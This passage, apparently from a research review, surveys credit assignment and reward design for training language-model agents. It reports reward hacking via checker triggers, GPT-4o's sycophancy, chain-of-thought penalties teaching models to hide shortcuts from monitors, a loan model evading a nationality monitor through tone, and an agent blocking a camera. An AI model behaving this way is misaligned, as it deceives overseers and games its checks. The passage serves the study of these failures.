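| Next page | No reward | 0 | −0.60 |

Clicking on the wrong item correctly scores lower than clicking on the right one, but it still earns a positive score because the agent recovered. The two scores differ only because of discounting, and would be equal with a discount factor of 1.

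GiGPO needs no critic and no extra runs. Finding the repeated states and comparing the returns adds less than 0.002% to the training time. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO had a success rate of 90.1% on ALFWorld and 76.3% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO.

Different states may look the same to an agent, though. Suppose two household agents both see a closed drawer, but only the first has already put the mug inside. The best possible return is 0.9 with the mug in the drawer and 0.6 without it. If both agents choose their best action, the average return is 0.75, and comparing returns with that average gives the second agent an advantage of −0.15 even though it acted correctly. *SHADOW* (Liu, Lu and Yang, 2026) separates states that look the same if the same action leads to different results, or if different actions are available. It also estimates advantages with GAE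 instead of comparing whole returns. On ALFWorld, the method reached 97.7% with the same 7-billion-parameter model. Some of its checks assume that the environment is deterministic.

When no state repeats, GiGPO has nothing to compare, so it uses only the GRPO score. *My FAULT* (2026) adds that GiGPO's outcome-based credit also vanishes when every attempt fails. These limits may explain Jung and colleagues' mixed results. With their 4-billion-parameter model, GiGPO scored higher than GRPO on ALFWorld (97.0% to 93.8%) but lower on WebShop (40.9% to 45.7%).

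Comparisons between a few actions are also noisy, so *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes whole-run and step-level credit at each decision in proportions that depend on how improbable the model's response was. This requires no extra runs because the probabilities are already recorded.

CRAFT compares each run with sibling runs, the other attempts in the same GRPO group, even when their states don't match exactly. It is designed for training with a teacher, a copy of the model that gets extra information. CRAFT weights sibling runs by how much the teacher favours their actions, to estimate whether following the teacher at a given step would have raised or lowered the score. Zhang treats such methods as candidate estimates of an action's effect, since none of them restarts a run to try a different action.

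### Judging turns after the run

A turn is easier to judge once the run is finished. A search that looked pointless on turn 5 may have found the document that settled the question on turn 30. HCAPO, a version of hindsight credit assignment for language-model agents, has a language model reassess each turn once the outcome is known. If the policy had a 20% chance of issuing a query, and the hindsight probability of that query given success is 60%, the query made success three times as likely.

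This replaces extra tool calls with extra text, which usually takes fewer resources. But the result is correct only if the language model's 60% estimate is the true probability of that query among successful runs. The model may assign the chosen query a high probability simply because its input includes what happened next. Zhang therefore classifies HCAPO's credit as relative to the model that produces it.

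SWEET-RL gives the critic privileged information that the agent never sees. According to Zhang, this can include the correct answer, the rest of the run and hidden parts of the environment. The critic scores each turn, and the training algorithm uses the scores to determine which of the agent's possible responses to prefer. For example, if a coding agent asks its user whether dates should include the time, a critic with access to the finished program can judge whether the question was worth asking.

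A baseline could safely use the correct answer, because it is fixed before the agent acts, but not the rest of the run, because that depends on the agent's action. A critic that scores turns directly can use both, but its scores are then judgements that may be wrong on average.

CriticSearch, which Jung and colleagues used for comparison, has a language model label each search as good or bad after reading the whole run and the reference answer. The labels raised the larger model's average from 60.1% to 62.3% but barely changed the smaller model's. PROVER used the same language model only to pick a segment and did better than CriticSearch with both models.

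Zhao and colleagues also tried a more detailed use of privileged information. They gave a frozen copy of the agent either the reference answer or written suggestions for each turn, and trained the agent to match the copy's probabilities for every token. With reference answers, the agent scored 0.277, slightly below its 0.284 without training. With suggestions, it scored 0.044, its runs shrank from 42 turns to 12, and in a third of them it never looked at an image. The researchers didn't establish the cause, but a copy that has been told what to do may skip the inspection that the agent still needs.

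### When a score measures a cause

All these methods assign each step a number, but many of the numbers are predictive credit in Zhang's sense, not causal credit. Zhang proves two results about when it is possible to measure causal credit.

The negative result uses the example of the server whose hidden setting depends on a coin toss. The agent uses command A when the setting is on and command B when it is off, and it always succeeds. The two possible worlds produce identical logs.

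| | Setting on | Setting off | Success rate of A | Success rate of B | Effect of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Only A works | Both work | 1 | 1/2 | +1/2 |
| World 2 | Both work | Only B works | 1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |

The agent's choices happen to avoid every combination that would fail, so a critic, a process reward model or an AI judge could not determine from any number of these logs whether A is better or worse than B.

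The positive result is that restoring the exact state does solve it. Suppose the researchers have a snapshot of the server from a run in which the setting was on and the agent used A. They restore it and try B. If B fails, they are in World 1, and if it works, they are in World 2. In general, let a be the action the agent took and a′ an alternative drawn from some chosen distribution. The effect is

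Δ = E[R(run with a) − R(run with a′)], with both runs starting from the same restored state

Zhang shows that the average difference over such pairs is an unbiased estimate of Δ, provided that both runs otherwise follow the same rules, including the policy that finishes the task, the step limit and the test of success. The two runs may share random events or draw new ones. Sharing them can reduce noise but doesn't change the expected difference.

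An action's effect depends on the alternative it is compared with. A good search query has zero effect compared with another query that works equally well, but a large effect compared with giving up. The effect also depends on which agent finishes the task, since a skilled agent can recover from a mistake that would cause a weaker agent to fail.

Logs can be enough under two further conditions. The logs must include everything that influences both the agent's choice and the result, and the agent must sometimes take each action in each recorded situation. The server example breaks the first condition because the hidden setting determines the command and affects whether it works.

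PROVER's resampling and C3's replays of a single message come close to Zhang's comparison. VinePPO does too, though Zhang cites a finding that giving a model its earlier text again doesn't always restore the exact internal state it had when writing. Zhang recommends repeating identical branches to see how much the results differ for this reason alone.

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun et al., 2026) applies the comparison to agents that answer questions by searching and reading. At a saved decision, the method restores the tools to their state at that point, runs the agent's action and an alternative, and has the same frozen policy finish both. The method chooses the alternative using only what came before the decision, so the alternative's score is a valid baseline.

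Replaying every decision would cost too much, so a network first predicts each decision's credit, d. The algorithm replays the decision with probability q and corrects the prediction if a replay takes place:

credit = d + (S/q)(D − d)

where D is the measured difference in the final score and S is 1 if the algorithm replayed the decision and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose the predicted effect d is 0.2, the replay probability q is 0.25, and the true effect is 0.5, with D equally likely to be 1 or 0. Without a replay, which happens three times out of four, the credit stays at 0.2. With a replay, the credit is 3.4 when D is 1 and −0.6 when D is 0, an average of 1.4. The overall average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.5, which matches the true effect even though the prediction was wrong. However, the credit is noisy because the rare replays cause large corrections.

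Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model eight times with each method. They counted an answer only if it was correct and cited all the necessary evidence. On HotpotQA questions, 56.7% of their method's answers met this standard, compared with 52.5% for a method that had the same access to replays but used a learned score without the correction. On the harder MuSiQue questions, the figures were 36.8% and 33.0%. The effect of any single update remained uncertain, so the gain came from many small improvements.

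### Tools and pages that cannot be reset

The agents in that experiment searched a fixed collection of passages on a local server, which always gives the same result for the same query. With real tools, a web page may have changed since the agent last read it, a call to an online service may time out, and restoring the transcript doesn't unsend an email. If a researcher restores only the text and tries another action, the difference in results may come from the changed page rather than the new action.

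One solution is to train in a copy of the environment that can be saved and restored, such as a virtual machine or a simulated shop. Replays then measure an action's effect in the copy. Whether the same action helps on the live site depends on how closely the copy matches the site.

When part of the environment can't be restored, a developer can still predict credit and check a sample of the predictions against real interventions. Lin, Wu and colleagues did this in *TRACER* (2026) for an agent that answers business questions from company databases. The agent's tools return so much text that a separate policy decides how much of each output to keep. A network predicts what would have happened if the agent had kept an output in full, and the policy learns from the predicted difference. The researchers then changed the treatment of single outputs in real runs and found that the predicted credit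 correlated with the measured consequences.

Unchecked predictions may still be useful for training, as the gains from fading step scores on Fine Cut suggest. But a developer can't conclude from these predictions that a particular tool call caused a success.

### Outcome rewards with more attempts

Training on outcome rewards avoids most of these difficulties because it requires no restored states, judges or step labels. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that outcome rewards often fall short on long tasks because developers run too few attempts at each one.

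GRPO learns from a task only if its group of n attempts contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a hard task with a success probability of p = 0.05, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32. Partial credit for each step would also provide a signal in groups where every attempt has the same outcome, but Pu and colleagues warn that it can reward progress in the wrong direction.

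They tested this view on AppWorld, where an agent writes and runs code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, often over dozens of turns. The agent got a reward only if it passed every test at the end. The training used large groups, kept the hardest tasks, used each batch of runs for a single update, and applied a mild penalty for moving away from the original model. A 14-billion-parameter model improved by more than 50 percentage points and completed 86.9% of the standard test tasks and 67.6% of the harder ones. It was at the top of the public leaderboard in February 2026. The same approach raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score by 16.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software.

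Jung and colleagues gave GRPO extra runs and found no improvement. But they added only as many runs as PROVER used for its continuations, far fewer than a fourfold increase in group size would add. Their larger model also succeeded on more than 90% of the household tasks after ordinary GRPO training, which left few tasks where more attempts could help.

Large groups also provide some step-level credit without any step scores. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof by Sullivan and Koller (2025) that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with an outcome reward contains an implicit process reward. Suppose four of eight attempts at a problem start by drawing a diagram, and three of those succeed. The other four start with algebra, and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.5, so each success scores +0.5 and each failure −0.5. The scores add up to +1 for the diagram attempts and −1 for the algebra attempts.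 Training therefore favours drawing a diagram, just as it would if a process reward model had scored that step. The effect depends on several attempts sharing the same opening up to a given step, which becomes less likely later in a run.

Pu and colleagues' leaderboard result is not a controlled test against finer-grained credit, because the entries used different models and tools, and the trained agent was allowed more turns in testing than in training. A direct comparison would train the same model with the same large groups, with and without step-level credit.

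## What happens when the supplied reward is wrong

Critics, group averages and replays all use the number the checker returns, so if that number is wrong, they give credit for the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers in language model training. They concluded that the damage depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the policy can learn to trigger the checker's mistakes.

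### Errors that don't depend on the answer

Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects right ones at rate b, regardless of what else the answer contains. If the model is right with probability p, its expected reward is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

and the gradient is (1 − a − b)∇p. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the gradient keeps its direction and shrinks to 70% of its size. The constant a is the same for every answer, so a baseline removes it. If a and b add up to 1, the reward contains no information about correctness, and if they add up to more than 1, training makes the model worse. The formula is exact for methods that only subtract an average, such as RLOO. GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another factor.

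A higher learning rate can restore the size of the gradient, but it also magnifies the noise. The table shows how many times more runs it takes to estimate the gradient as precisely as with a perfect checker, assuming that all answers have the same squared gradient. All three checkers shrink the gradient to 70%.

| Checker | Model right 1% of the time | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 30% of right answers | 1.4 | 1.9 | 44 |
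| Accepts 30% of wrong answers | 44 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Rejects 20% of right answers, accepts 10% of wrong ones | 20 | 2.0 | 34 |

On hard questions, false acceptances do far more harm than false rejections because they greatly outnumber the few right answers. This may help explain a result by Rad that Gupta and Joshi report. A model trained to write code scored 20.8 with a clean reward. With the false acceptance and false rejection rates summing to 0.7, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

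Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In an experiment by Lv, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, and it reached 75.9% with no errors. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing, as the formula predicts. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, where the formula predicts just slower learning.

Random errors can also lower final accuracy, not just delay it. Many developers add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the original. The errors shrink the reward signal but not the penalty, so training settles closer to where it started. El Mansouri found accuracy losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points with such a penalty and a fixed amount of training. Those runs left out PPO's clipping, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the set-up probably accounts for part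 of the loss.

Gupta and Joshi also collected error rates for real checkers. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Random errors at those rates would shrink the gradient to 90% and 50% of its size, respectively, but most of the errors aren't random. For example, a rule that rejects "0.5" because the label is "1/2" will do so every time.

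### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not have wanted. Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly, and the checker also accepts any answer that contains the word "python". An answer with that word always earns 1, while other answers earn 0.3 on average. A baseline can't remove this difference, because the word is part of the answer, so writing "python" still has a positive advantage under the supplied reward.

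The model may also be unable to recover. Once every answer contains the word, every answer in a group earns a reward of 1 and GRPO's scores are all zero, so training no longer favors correct answers over wrong ones.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues altered the checker for a set of arithmetic tasks so that it accepted wrong answers containing a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the trigger was starting with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because its advantage was too small. The damage increased with the trigger's advantage and with how often the model used it before training.

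Models also learn to produce outputs that real checkers wrongly approve. One language-model judge tended to approve stock opening phrases, and after training against it, 94% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:". Another judge approved some empty answers, and five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers.

A systematic error does less harm if the policy can't trigger it at will. Incomplete test suites for a set of programming problems raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on separate tests barely changed, and false acceptances did not become more common over 800 training steps. In a similar case, researchers replaced all the correct labels with the model's own wrong answers, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 9.8 points.

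If the error rates are known, an algorithm can correct for them by replacing each reward r with (r − a)/(1 − a − b), where a is the fraction of wrong answers marked correct and b is the fraction of correct answers marked wrong. On average, the corrected reward equals the true one. This only works if a and b are the same for all answers. A related correction failed on labels made from the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

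If a policy can exploit a checker's errors, the checker itself has to change. Li and colleagues retrained judges on the triggers they had found, which prevented all eight collapses in their tests. A fresh search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues instead replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. They had to use the perfect checker at every second step to prevent a collapse, and even then the model kept writing the trigger.

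### Why random rewards improved some models

A reward decided by a fair coin toss has a = b = 0.5, so its expected gradient is zero. Yet in one experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the test and also tried rewarding wrong answers. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers both helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but did little for Llama 3.1 8B or made it worse.

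One explanation for the gains from incorrect rewards is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B completed only 3.8%. On a benchmark that did not overlap with the training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* adds that a mismatch in the prompt format probably made the model's initial score too low, so some of the apparent improvement may come from adapting to the format.

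Another explanation is PPO's clipping. With the usual limit of 20%, PPO stops pushing a token's probability down from 0.9 once it falls below 0.72, and would stop pushing it up only above 1.08. No probability can exceed 1, so only the lower limit has any effect. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, but clipping limits only the downward pushes, so tokens that were already likely become more likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing code, and strengthening this habit might have raised its score.

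*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. It also questions whether contamination explains its results, because its training data didn't appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But the memorization argument is about the test questions, and checking the training data doesn't show whether the model had already seen those. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that clipping has too small an effect to provide a useful signal, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

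*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2, an open model, on prompts made of random tokens, again with random rewards. Some prompts also told the model to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning, although they contained no problem. After 500 steps, accuracy differed sharply between training with and without the instruction. The paper's explanation is that an instruction can bring out useful behaviour the model already has, which some random updates then reinforce.

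The cause is still disputed, but these experiments affect how much weight other results deserve. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. If a Qwen model trained with a noisy reward improves on an old benchmark, the reward may have contributed little to the improvement. A comparison run with random rewards would help show how much it contributed.

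### User ratings and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable responses, so the new signal probably made sycophancy worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the signal's effect. Other changes, including one to how the model used its memory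 of past conversations, may also have contributed.

As a hypothetical example of how a useful signal can have this effect, suppose the primary reward gives an honest response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The honest response scores higher until the weight on user ratings reaches about 43%. Above that, training rewards flattery more, even though neither source of reward has changed.

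OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but one measure in such trials is the thumbs-up rating, which shares the bias of the new reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway because users in the trial had liked it.

The ratings also came too early to reflect the consequences of a response. OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may approve of a response that encourages them to quit their job and regret quitting a month later, but the model is trained on the rating from the first day.

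### Penalties on written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, it sometimes writes openly about taking a shortcut, such as making a test pass without fixing the bug. A developer could penalize such passages, but that doesn't necessarily discourage the shortcut itself. Suppose an honest attempt gets an average reward of 0.4, a shortcut gets 1, and mentioning a shortcut reduces the reward by 0.8. A shortcut the model mentions then gets 0.2, which is less than an honest attempt gets, but an unmentioned one still gets 1.

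| Behaviour | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 1 | 0.2 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

The penalty makes honesty better than an openly discussed shortcut, but an unmentioned shortcut is still better than both.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) reported that penalizing a model's "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intent.

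Google found the same pattern in a run where such a penalty had accidentally reached the written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). During training, language about reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

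If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would rise from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would fall only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the language would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, Google found that the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any production model, so it isn't evidence that Gemini 4 Argon learned to hide shortcuts.

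Accidents of this kind don't always have a measurable effect. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models and concluded that this was unlikely to have done much harm. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the arguments for that conclusion and notes that Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models.

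A training term that has nothing to do with shortcuts can also put pressure on a model's reasoning. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which a model learned to hack its tests. The model's written reasoning matched its actions in the run without a KL penalty, but not in the run with one. A KL penalty discourages text that the original model was unlikely to write, which could include plans to cheat. With only one run of each kind, the difference might be due to chance.

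*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Such claims depend on how cheating is counted. Google's run shows that a count based on what models admit in their reasoning can fall while cheating increases.

### Cutting the link to later rewards

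Some reward hacks need several steps, and the early ones pay off only later. Credit assignment is what teaches an agent to take those early steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose breaking the link on purpose. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the two kinds of training maximize

ordinary training: rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA: rₜ + approvalₜ

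The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only by taking steps that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which they scored on the model's own tests. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Suppose easy and thorough tests both get a reward of 0.9, and the code then gets 1 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, which gives 1.9 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones. Under MONA, writing either kind of test gets only the 0.9, so training doesn't favor easy tests.

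Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary training produced models that wrote simple tests, along with code that passed those tests but often failed a separate set of good ones. MONA's models got less reward in training but did better on the good tests. Both methods used the same step rewards. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which may have affected what it learned.

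In the second setting, a model summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor but still scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and used the tone to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

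The third setting was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The designers wanted it to push in only one box, so the run ended when a camera detected a box falling in. But an agent that blocked the camera with one box could push in both, which earned more reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the agent trained with MONA did not.

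Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA will usually earn less reward than ordinary training, since it doesn't try to maximize the total. Along with bad strategies, it gives up good ones that the overseer wouldn't recognize as good. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. In the grid, they measured the effect of poor approval directly by adding noise to it. As the noise increased, agents that looked only one step ahead stopped completing the task and needed a longer horizon. With moderate noise, some horizons were long enough for agents to solve the task but too short for them to learn the hack.

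MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected output. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough. They intend it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

### Does finer credit reduce reward hacking?

Accurate credit for a faulty reward can make reward hacking easier to learn. Suppose a coding agent weakens a test file on turn 5, and the tests pass on turn 40. Replays from just before the edit pass the tests 20% of the time, and replays from just after it pass 90%. The edit gets a credit of +0.7, which correctly measures its effect on the reward. GRPO would give all 40 turns the same score, so it would need more runs to single out the edit. Accurate credit would also make the edit easier to find for a developer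 who reviewed the turns with the most credit.

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's approval with the result of a replay, in which a frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the decision. The reward hacking came back. The model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy responded to that signal. VinePPO and PROVER use a similar kind of replay to measure steps.

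A learned process reward model has a different weakness, because each step it scores gives the policy another chance to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained with GRPO against such a model. Rephrasing the policy's responses without changing their meaning removed 43% of the gain in reward, which means much of what the policy had learned was style. In another experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31% when a process reward model scored its answers. Taking the minimum of the step scores, as PURE does, can't correct a scorer's bias toward a certain style. One safer arrangement used the process reward model only when every attempt at a question had failed, and otherwise used a final-answer checker.

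*VICT* (2026) ties credit more closely to the checker. In its flight-booking example, the checker tests whether the agent completed the booking, kept to the budget and chose the right route. An action gets credit only if the method can link it to one of these tests, so idle steps in a successful run earn nothing and a developer can see why each action was rewarded. The tests still have to be right. If the budget test read the price from a form the agent fills in, the agent would also get credit for entering a false price.
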